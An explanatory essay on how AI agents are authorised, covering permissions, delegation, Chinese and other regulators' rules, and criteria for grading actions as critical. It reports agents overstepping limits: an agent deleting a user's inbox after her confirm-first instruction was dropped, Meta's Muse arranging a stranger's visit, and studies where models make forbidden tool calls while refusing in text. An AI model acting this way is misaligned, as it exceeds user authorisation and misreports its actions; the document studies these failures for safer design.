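# Authorising AI agents by scenario: which actions need a second confirmation and which decisions should stay with the person

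## What it means to authorise an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as email, payment or file services. Authorising one means deciding which tasks it may pursue on a person's behalf, which of its actions need that person's agreement first, and which decisions the person keeps. Consumers as well as companies now face these choices. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a product with a free tier that works through a chat window and a browser in Meta's cloud. Katie Paul, reporting on the same launch, wrote that Muse can reach email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, among others, and that the user chooses which.

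Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes systems that decide and act with limited human supervision to reach complex goals. The disagreement matters less for authorisation than it might seem, because an agent affects the world through its tools, however independent it is. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) bases its definition on this use of tools to affect the world.

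### One errand, and what a refusal cannot catch

Suppose someone tells an agent to book their trip to a cousin's wedding, pay for it, clear the old travel emails and reply to the invitation.

The model cannot do any of this by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes a loop that starts when the developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Other software reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or finishes. An email leaves the account only when software executes a "send" call containing an address and text, so a model can write "I have replied to your cousin" when nothing has been sent.

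A check or a question to the user can come between the request and its execution. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It does not prescribe how a product should ask.

Chatbots rely heavily on a different safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training carries over poorly to tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time in 17,420 trials across fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. In some trials, the model made the forbidden call and then declined the request in its final text. This happened 219 times even in the third of trials where the system prompt instructed the model to verify that each action was authorised.

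In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took requests that five open models had refused in chat and posed matching versions with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of these versions led to an unsafe tool call. The model with the lowest figure scored low partly because it rarely called tools. It made a call on 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The models were small or older, and the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it when acting as an agent.

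A more basic difficulty is that the errand contains nothing the agent should refuse, yet the agent could still do damage by buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong weekend or deleting the only email that holds the hotel confirmation.

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The agent ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, and the same workflow had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the real inbox filled the model's working context, the software compressed that context, and her instruction was dropped. Her instruction was only text in that context, whereas a confirmation rule in the software that executes the agent's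 calls would have stopped the deletion even after the instruction was gone.

### Permission, authorisation and delegation

A permission is a technical setting that lets the agent take a kind of action. An authorisation is the user's decision that the agent may take an action or pursue a task. Delegation means handing over a decision as well as its execution. In the errand, the agent may have permission to send mail from the user's account and authorisation to send one message to the cousin, but the user has not delegated the decision about what the relationship with the cousin requires.

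Security engineers often use the word "authorization" for both what the user has authorised and what the system permits. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define it as determining which actions and resources an identified party may use. Their example of an agent booking a holiday shows why the system's permissions need to match what the user authorised. A user could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to respect a budget, but then the budget holds only if the model follows the instruction. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit, so that the agent can't spend more than the user authorised.

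Delegating to an AI agent takes more than giving it access. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility, which brings accountability for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) compares it to a contract that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. A permission usually leaves out the purpose. For example, the mail permission that lets an agent answer an invitation would also let it send a resignation letter.

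A sale on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 shows how the three can differ. A seller, Matt Robb, let Muse handle a listing. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that the agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Robb explained that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let the agent go ahead, and that he had expected another approval before a visit (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026).

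Muse clearly had permission to send messages, but it was unclear whether it had authorisation to arrange a visit. Sood noted that Meta was still investigating whether the agent had overstepped or had used an approval it already held. By Robb's account, he had never handed over the decision to invite a stranger to his home. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treated the case as a question of how much access agents should have, but tighter access would have solved only part of the problem. A seller who wants an agent to answer buyers has to let it send messages, and those messages can include the seller's address.

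Permissions also tend to outlive the task that justified them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for cases where what an agent can in effect do becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than what the user originally granted. For example, a user might open a whole mailbox so that an agent can clear some travel emails for a wedding, then leave that access in place afterwards. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes authorisation that is explicit, specific to one task and revocable without closing the underlying account.

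### Why phone permissions fit badly

On Android and iOS, an app declares in advance which resources it wants, such as the camera or the contact list, and the user must agree before the app can use each one, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains. Some systems ask when the user installs the app and others when the app first needs the resource. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, find both approaches unsuitable for most of what agents do. Asking at installation requires someone to know what the program will need, but an agent works out its steps after it has read the request and seen what its first calls return. Asking at the moment of use works for an app that uses a handful of resources. An agent booking one flight may need a name, a date of birth, the travel dates and a card number, and a prompt for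 each would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Wu and colleagues would still keep the older kind of permission for some jobs, such as connecting an account.

An agent also combines data from different services. Access to a calendar and access to a travel site seem harmless separately, but together they reveal when the user's home will be empty. Booth and colleagues list how to judge the sensitivity of such combined data as an open question. Permission settings for one route to a service also don't apply when the agent takes another. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, offered no such policies and opened Gmail freely.

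A list of resources also can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a faulty or malicious booking tool might ask for a passport number for a domestic flight, and the list would have no entry for "passport number, to this site, for this trip". *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines a further problem with agents that operate a phone's screen. They run into the phone's own permission pop-ups in the middle of a task and have to answer them, even though the pop-ups are meant to get a decision from the user.

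Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Agents often violate it from the start, because a model can use only the tools and data it has been told about, so developers tend to expose all of them. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone could set such a minimum for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and current products do little to solve this problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* cites one agent, IronClaw, that offers four coarse permissions, and describes finer control as uncommon.

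### Three classes of decision

An alternative is to sort decisions instead of resources. An autonomous decision is one the agent may take and carry out without asking. An authorised decision is one it may carry out only once the user has agreed. A reserved decision belongs to the user alone, whatever the agent is able to do. Chinese official rules use a division of this kind. Applied to the errand, it might look like this:

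| Step | Provisional class | Grounds for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Find the date; search flights and rooms | Autonomous | Few, though the calendar may show private appointments |
| Choose the flight and the hotel | Authorised | A traveller with fixed habits may not want to be asked |
| Pay | Authorised | A spending limit could make small sums autonomous |
| Clear the old travel emails | Authorised | Moving them to a recoverable folder could be autonomous |
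| Draft the reply | Autonomous | Few, as long as nothing leaves the account |
| Decide what the reply says to the cousin | Reserved | "Book my trip" already implies a yes |
| Send the reply | Authorised | The user may regard the original request as consent |

The instruction to clear old emails is ambiguous. "Clear" could mean archive or delete, and "old" could include last year's ticket, which still has a refund pending. The table separates actions largely by whether they can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues count deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible, so drafting and sending are in different rows.

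The reserved row is the most contestable. One could fairly call a bare acceptance authorised, since someone who asks for travel to a wedding has already decided to attend. But a reply usually has to cover more, such as whom the guest is bringing and whether they will come to the family dinner the night before. An agent could assemble a plausible answer from old messages, and the cousin would take it as the user's own. For tasks where success depends on preference rather than fact, Tomašev and colleagues expect a human to specify what counts as good and to give feedback as the work proceeds. That is weaker than reserving the decision, since the agent still proposes the answer.

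Agents may not be able to do this sorting reliably themselves. The ones in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. Stronger models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, it is safer to put the boundaries in the software that executes the calls, as Yue's inbox suggests.

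### Control and attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They describe five levels of autonomy and oppose building systems at the highest level, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They base their argument on a value-by-value review of research and products, not on measured rates of harm. Defenders of full autonomy reply that it could help compensate for human error or solve global problems, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even then.

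Their conclusion doesn't settle the wedding errand, because the scale measures who controls the program, not what a given action can do. An agent well below the top level can still empty a bank account if it has access to one, which is one of the dangers they mention themselves.

Short of full autonomy, the user faces a trade-off between attention and control, since every question the agent asks takes some attention and every question it skips takes away some control. The table above implies five interruptions for one errand, not counting questions about a passport number or a cancellation fee. People who face too many prompts tend to grant too much, an effect known as prompt fatigue, while automatic approval leaves them with less insight into what they have allowed. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined mostly either prompted users frequently or relied on an automatic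 reviewer that users had little control over.

Unclear limits can make people reluctant to use an agent even before it first asks them to confirm an action. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go. A person who does not know what an agent will do when told to "clear the old travel emails" may prefer to delete them by hand.

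## Official rules that sort decisions into classes

The three classes used for the wedding errand follow a Chinese policy document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it on 8 May 2026 with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation.

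Most of the document is industrial policy. It promotes agents in 19 kinds of application, from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited a State Council target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The official also acknowledged that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. Only item 6 of the document's 38 deals directly with who makes which decision.

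### Item 6 and its gaps

Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent makes on its own. The permissions each kind requires should also be clear. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and an agent may not go beyond what the user authorised. All of this is subject to law, social morality and ethical norms, so presumably a user's agreement cannot make an unlawful action acceptable.

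The item does not assign any actions to classes, so readers cannot tell from it whether an agent may pay a bill or delete a file, or whether companies should sort actions themselves or wait for a regulator to do it. The word "authorisation" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one agreement when the user hands over the task or a fresh approval before each step. For the wedding errand, the user would be asked once in the first case and five times in the second.

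It is also unclear how much of a reserved decision the user must handle personally. An agent might be allowed to prepare the decision, for instance by drafting the reply to the cousin. A user who finds these decisions tedious might want to hand them over completely, but the word "exclusively" suggests that they can't. However, item 13 encourages companies to define both sides' rights and responsibilities in their user agreements, so some of the answers may end up in terms of service that few people read.

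The user's right to the final say is hard to apply to actions that nobody can undo. A traveller can still cancel a refundable room after learning that the agent booked it, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent to the cousin. The user has the final say over an irreversible action only if they hear about it beforehand and can stop it, and in that case the agent is no longer deciding alone. Item 6 therefore seems to exclude irreversible actions from the autonomous class, although the regulators did not state this.

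Item 11 sorts agents differently, by application scenario and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which scenarios are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance and report information, while platforms and industry bodies handle much of the oversight.

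This grades the product, whereas item 6 grades the decision, and the document does not connect the two. An office assistant falls under the lighter regime even if it can delete every email in a mailbox. A phone assistant that pays bills is harder to classify. Item 22 promotes bill payment and online shopping as consumer uses, but payments are also part of finance, which item 21 covers only for uses such as fraud detection and credit risk.

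The rules also leave a gap in court cases. Item 30 encourages agents that organise case materials, review evidence and generate legal documents. If the judge is the user, item 6 gives the judge the final say over what the agent does, and deciding the case would presumably be a reserved decision. But the litigants, who have the most to lose from a mistake, are not users, so item 6 gives them no right to know that an agent helped review the evidence. Permit applicants are in the same position when one of item 29's agents for administrative approval handles their applications.

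The Opinions set no start date, no enforcement timetable and no penalty for a company that classifies decisions badly. The ministries promise only to refine supporting policies and adjust them over time. Some commentaries report enforcement from 15 July 2026, but they have probably confused the Opinions with separate Chinese measures on human-like AI services, which took effect that day. The news site AlgeriaTech expects enforcement by late 2026 and warns that companies without the right paperwork could have their products blocked. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI laws, so legislation may follow.

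### One flight, several classifications

Commentators have filled in the missing examples themselves, and their results differ a good deal, as a simple request shows. *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, gives the example of a user who asks a phone agent to book a flight to Shanghai next week on a budget of 5,000 yuan. The agent reads the calendar, confirms the traveller's identity details, compares prices, picks a flight, submits the order and calls a payment tool. It then enters the trip in the calendar and may later have to change the booking or claim a refund.

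AlgeriaTech's version of the Chinese scheme has a top tier for actions that are irreversible, exceed a financial threshold set by the application or disclose personal data to third parties. Its examples are bank transfers, signing contracts and exporting data. Buying the ticket does all three on a small scale, because it moves money, makes a contract and passes the traveller's details to an airline. Entering the trip in the calendar would be autonomous, like most of what scheduling assistants do.

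None of these criteria appears in item 6. They are reasonable, but they come from AlgeriaTech, so a company would be wrong to cite them as Chinese requirements.

The site also calls its top tier "user-only", yet would let an agent carry out a transfer after "active human confirmation". Under the wording of item 6, that is an authorised decision. Geopolitechs says actions in the first class must always stay under direct human control. On that reading, the agent could fill in the order, but the traveller would have to press the payment button. The traveller would then perform the act instead of answering a question about it, which they might do while busy with something else.

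The choice between AlgeriaTech's first and second tiers matters just as much. In the second tier, the user authorises a task once, when assigning it, and the agent can take any step within the task's scope without further approval. If payment were in this tier, a user who said "book me a flight for under 5,000 yuan" would already have authorised the payment.

AlgeriaTech adds that the same action can fall into different tiers depending on the setting. A diagnostic recommendation would be in the top tier in a hospital but could be autonomous in an office tool. That fits the spirit of item 11, though again the regulators did not set it out. The site also describes recalls as the technical ability to roll back an agent's actions. This has less support, because item 11 mentions product recalls, which ordinarily means withdrawing a faulty product from use. An undo function would help the traveller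 more than a recall, but the document does not require one.

### Chinese proposals for drawing the line

At a seminar at Fudan University's law school, Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, suggested sorting tasks by risk (Ning, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外*). The agent would handle low-risk, procedural errands such as booking tickets and looking up information. Acts of personal status, such as marrying or adopting, and the disposal of assets would count as high-risk. For those, the user would either act personally or give a separate confirmation just before the agent acts. Providers would also have to keep complete logs.

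Chi thus puts ticket booking in the lowest category, while AlgeriaTech's criteria would put it in the highest. They differ less if "booking" excludes payment, and Ning's summary of the seminar adds that sensitive areas such as financial payments need an extra lock. But a booking without payment often reserves nothing. A company that followed Chi's proposal would still have to decide whether spending 5,000 yuan on a plane ticket is a routine errand or a disposal of assets.

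The proposal also leaves open whether high-risk acts are reserved for the person or only need authorisation. Confirmation might well be enough for selling shares, but it seems unsuitable for getting married, where the law may require the person to be present anyway.

At the same seminar, a law scholar from Renmin University proposed a rule that would legally treat whatever an agent declares to another party on the user's instructions as the user's own declaration, possibly with an exception for public safety and for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang, a law professor at Fudan, objected that people differ widely on what counts as major, and that the exception would need a clear legal consequence. Li thought a vague exception would make transactions in general less secure.

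Li's objection is strong because the Renmin rule would operate after the event. A seller might find out weeks later that a purchase fell within the exception and did not bind the buyer. Chi's proposal only determines when the agent should stop and ask, and an unnecessary question takes up only some attention. The Renmin rule would decide whether a contract exists, so it needs a much more precise dividing line than Chi's.

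An associate professor of law at Wuhan University approached authorisation through its scope. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) argues that a user's clear and specific authorisation should be enough for an agent to operate apps in the user's account, without the app owner's consent as well. Three supplementary principles limit and support this basic rule:

- The task scenario determines how far the authorisation reaches, in line with the principle of minimum necessity in China's Personal Information Protection Law.
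- Technical protocols and industry rules handle the practical side, such as how an agent calls a service.
- Regulators deal with fraud, hacking and the misuse of personal data under existing law, and industry bodies set standards for matters such as the design of authorisation screens.

Only the principle about task scenarios concerns what an agent may do within a task. In the article's example, someone who asks for a high-speed rail ticket authorises the agent to search, choose a seat, order and pay. The agent may not go through chat histories or photo albums while doing this. The user should also be able to interrupt the agent and take over at any time, and logs should make its actions traceable.

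This principle limits authorisation to what the task needs, but it does not rank the actions within the task. Searching for a train and paying for the ticket both count as necessary, so neither requires a second confirmation. The principle therefore protects the traveller's privacy but does little to stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket. The author concedes that a broad one-off authorisation may not match the specific task, and that the parties may struggle to establish its scope in a dispute.

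Industry standards now in preparation take a similar approach. Cui (2026) reported in *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* that work on two of them began at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. The Cyber Security Association of China proposed both, and the payment company Ant Group is drafting them with research institutes, telecom operators and other firms. One covers identity and authorisation, and would grant permissions as a task requires them and withdraw them when the task ends. This would address the problem of an agent keeping mailbox access after it has finished an errand. The other covers an agent's behaviour while it runs, from the user's intention through the plan and tool calls to the result, so that a system can detect when the agent drifts from its task.

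At the same conference, Fu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, discussed the case of Summer Yue's deleted inbox. Fu traced the risk to agents' lack of an independent, verifiable identity. If a mail service can't distinguish the user's actions from the agent's, it can't set separate limits for the agent. An identity would have let the service identify who was deleting the emails, but the service would still have needed a confirmation rule tied to that identity.

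The Huxiu article describes an "action control layer", separate from the model, that could apply such a rule. It would check identity and risk before every tool call, and would hold a high-risk action until a person confirmed it or a delay had passed. The user's authorisation would be a structured record with fields for the person represented, the budget and the expiry date. The software would then enforce the 5,000 yuan limit for the Shanghai flight. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, the second could have no more authority than the first. The software would still need a list of high-risk actions, which item 6 does not supply.

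### Who draws the line in other official texts

Other Chinese bodies have added guidance since May. According to Huxiu, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, treats agent risks as a separate category and covers them from design to decommissioning. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had already released security guidelines for individuals and organisations that deploy agents. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, these are meant to help users assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely and in line with existing law.

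China's state-backed payments industry association issued a convention on 24 August 2026 under the central bank's guidance. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that the convention introduces a "know your agent" mechanism, meant to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions. The name echoes banks' "know your customer" checks. Cui describes a commercial service that Ant Group has built on the same idea. The service verifies the agent's identity and authorisation before a transaction, watches for departures from the user's intention during it and keeps evidence afterwards. Knowing which agent paid, and for whom, makes an unauthorised payment easier to trace, but it helps less when a properly identified agent makes a mistake, such as booking a trip for the wrong weekend.

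Outside mainland China, official texts mostly focus on approval by a person at chosen points. They include guidance from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026), Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies. The EU AI Act has a broader rule on human oversight. The texts differ in who picks the points and in legal force.

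| Text | Who decides where a person must step in | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | Left open | Policy guidelines without a start date |
| PCPD | The organisation using the agent, guided by examples | General reference, alongside a binding privacy ordinance |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation deploying the agent | Voluntary |
| CISA and partners | The designers of the system | Advisory |
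| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the provider, which can leave some measures to the deployer | Binding for high-risk systems once those obligations apply |

The Hong Kong guidance is the most specific about actions. It says organisations should keep a human in final control where an agent's decisions may significantly affect individuals, including over "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions". Its examples are approving the transfer of personal data to third parties, permanently deleting personal data and changing system configurations. They don't include payments, although the guidance mentions elsewhere that agents make them. The omission is understandable for a privacy regulator, but it makes the list a poor guide to spending.

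"Atypical" is a useful addition because an action can be harmless as a type but odd for a particular agent. A fixed list of dangerous actions would miss a travel assistant opening the payroll files. The examples are less helpful. Read literally, they would require approval for every booking, because a company's travel assistant sends personal data to a third party whenever it gives an airline a passenger's name. The condition about significant effects on individuals probably exempts routine bookings, but the company has to decide whether it does.

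The commissioner addresses the recommendation with these examples to organisations and does not extend it to individual users. Individuals get the more general advice to keep a human in the loop for decisions with a significant impact. The accompanying security checklist, which draws on the TC260 guidelines, includes defining high-risk operations in advance and managing them through the agent's own security mechanisms. The guidance is not binding, but the privacy ordinance is, and under it the organisation is accountable because an agent is not a legal person. An organisation can therefore break the law if its agent uses personal data for a new purpose without the person's consent, even if someone in the office approved the action.

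In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator issued a framework asking organisations to set checkpoints for human approval. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) calls this approach bottom-up and contrasts it with China's top-down one. The contrast holds for industrial priorities, because the Chinese ministries named the sectors they want to develop. But they prescribed less than "top-down" suggests about which actions need a person, and companies in both places have to work out most of that themselves.

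CISA and its partners are more definite that the system's designers, not the agent, should choose which actions need human sign-off. This is sensible because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners, and an attacker who can mislead an agent about a task could also mislead it about whether the task is risky. Law firms have started to work on the same problem for companies. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, discuss where to place approval points for high-risk actions and describe agent governance as moving from reviewing content to controlling actions.

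Designers don't know the user's circumstances. They can require sign-off for every deletion, but they can't know which old emails still matter or which messages to a cousin are delicate. The agent still carries out the action after a person approves it, so these approval rules produce authorised decisions. Item 6 is unusual because it reserves a class of decisions exclusively for the user, although the regulators assigned no decisions to it.

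Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only legislation in the table. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, so it would not normally cover an agent that books holidays. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, autonomy and context of use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

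AlgeriaTech observes that the Act classifies whole systems by their use, not individual actions. This is largely right, but Article 14 has an exception. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the requirement where it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Elsewhere, a deployer cannot drop the check to save time, because legislators decided which action requires it.

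## How an action is graded as critical

Most official texts leave organisations to draw up their own lists of high-risk actions, so organisations need criteria. An action is critical if getting it wrong would cause harm that is large or hard to undo. Researchers who grade agents' actions mostly look at five things: whether anyone can undo the action, how much the user could lose, how sensitive the data is, who else is affected, and how far the action departs from what the user asked for.

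### Five criteria

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to repair a mistake. The examples here apply these classes to everyday errands.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Searching for flights | Act alone |
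| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Moving an email to an archive folder | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking a room with a £10 cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting an account that customer service can restore | Ask each time |
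| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emailing the cousin | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can already restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message to an outsider is therefore R4, even in an app that lets the sender delete it, because the recipient may have read it.

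Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file, they also deleted a paragraph that someone else had added in the meantime.

How critical an action is also depends on how long it can easily be undone. In workshops for *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), experts pointed out that some apps let people retract a message for only a couple of minutes, and that an order is harder to cancel once it has shipped.

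Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8 per cent of about a million tool calls. A model judged each call in isolation, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Irreversible actions probably make up a larger share of personal errands, which tend to end in a payment or a message.

The size of a loss is separate from whether it can be undone, since a £3 coffee and a £600 non-refundable ticket are equally final. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless question, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should never run. Turan chose these figures rather than measuring them, and the results depend heavily on them. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, asking about almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

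Data sensitivity covers a gap in the first two criteria. An agent that reads bank transactions to help with a trip budget changes nothing and spends nothing, so it would count as R0 under those criteria. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, therefore records the type of action separately from the type of data. Reading a bank statement is then a harmless type of action on a sensitive type of data, and a user can have a rule about either.

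Zhang and colleagues left effects on other people out of their first draft and added them after the workshops. For example, an agent that shares a friend's phone number may not harm the user, but the friend never agreed to it and can't take the number back.

How far an action departs from the user's request can matter more than all of these. In a simulated day that Yan scripted, the agent books a $35 ride to the airport, which the task requires, and later proposes a $25 lounge pass that nobody asked for. The lounge pass is the overreach, even though the ride would be graded as more critical on price alone. *MobileGrail* (2026), which describes a safety check for agents that operate phones, defines an unsafe action as one that would violate the user's authorisation or the applicable policy.

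Whether an action fits the task also affects whether practitioners permit it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Other factors were the action's scope and risk, the practitioner's familiarity with the agent, and the environment the agent ran in.

Sometimes a request is too vague to tell how far an action departs from it. The labelling instructions in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) send an action to a person if a safety-critical detail is missing, if its authorisation is known only from hearsay, or if the request could refer to several objects. "Clear the old travel emails" would probably be sent to a person for the last reason.

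### Why the tool's name is not enough

A tool called "send" can deliver a note to oneself or a resignation letter. The two actions differ in their recipient and text, which appear only in the inputs to each call.

On a phone screen, even an action's inputs may not show whether it is critical, because a "Send" button sometimes commits the user and sometimes only opens a confirmation page. According to *MobileGrail*, a small model running on the phone lacks the knowledge to distinguish the two, and teaching it app by app would not generalise. The system may therefore block the agent as early as the first step that no legitimate reading of the request explains, and it must block the agent at the step that would commit the violation.

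Closing a browser tab is another example, because it can be harmless or can lose unsaved writing, depending on the browser and the type of text box. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's restore function. Unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a formatted editor came back in none of them.

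The Model Context Protocol lets tool makers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside systems. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers wrote that an app might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. Unmarked tools are treated as the riskiest case. But the marks are only hints, and a dishonest tool maker can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

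Even hints given honestly can be too crude, because none describes how to reverse an action or what that would cost. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. If an app asked the user to confirm every action graded R2 or higher, relying on the hints would make it skip confirmation for 20 tools that needed it under the researchers' labels, and ask for it for 41 that did not.

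Their labels are not a gold standard either. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and when one of the two rated 148 of the tools again, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. Most of the others were higher. The two sets differed partly in whether they counted the chance that an outsider would notice a change.

Their system handles the problem of names by grading each tool according to the most serious thing it can do, then lowering the grade only for narrow, recognised forms of a call. For email, this would put "send" in R4 by default and lower it when the only recipient is the user's own address. The software would keep the resignation letter in R4 without having to understand what a resignation is.

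### How well models grade actions

Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to have models grade how critical an action is, using systems now well out of date. Their workshops with 12 experts produced a taxonomy of ten categories, including the user's intent, the impact on the user and on others, reversibility, and what happens if someone repeats the action. Reversibility had five grades, from instantly reversible to irreversible without outside help.

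They then asked 15 people to record actions in phone apps that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators rated the impact of each action as minimal (the agent could go ahead), moderate (the annotator would want to confirm first) or significant (the annotator would want to take over). These levels correspond closely to autonomous, authorised and reserved decisions. Of the 209 usable recordings, 26.8 per cent were minimal, 49.3 per cent moderate and 23.9 per cent significant.

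The best of the five models, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screens, matched the human rating 58.37 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3 per cent, so the model did only about nine points better. It also tended to overestimate impact, and in one case rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

The scores are out of date, but the figures on human agreement are still useful. The first two annotators agreed on the overall level in 95.0 per cent of cases, but on reversibility in only 55.5 per cent. They apparently found it easier to say whether they wanted to be asked than whether they could undo the action.

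Yan's system, from August 2026, doesn't ask a model how risky an action is. It asks what a tool does and leaves the judgement to the user's rules. It works as follows:

1. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, receives the list of available tools.
2. A model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs. It labels the type of action (such as read, delete, send or spend), any sensitive data involved, and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world.
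3. The proxy stores these labels.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks for the user's rules on those labels. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a question.
5. If several rules match, the proxy applies the strictest. Suppose a user allows sending but forbids access to financial data. The proxy then blocks a tool that emails bank statements.

If no rule matches, or the model reports low confidence in its labels, the proxy asks the user.

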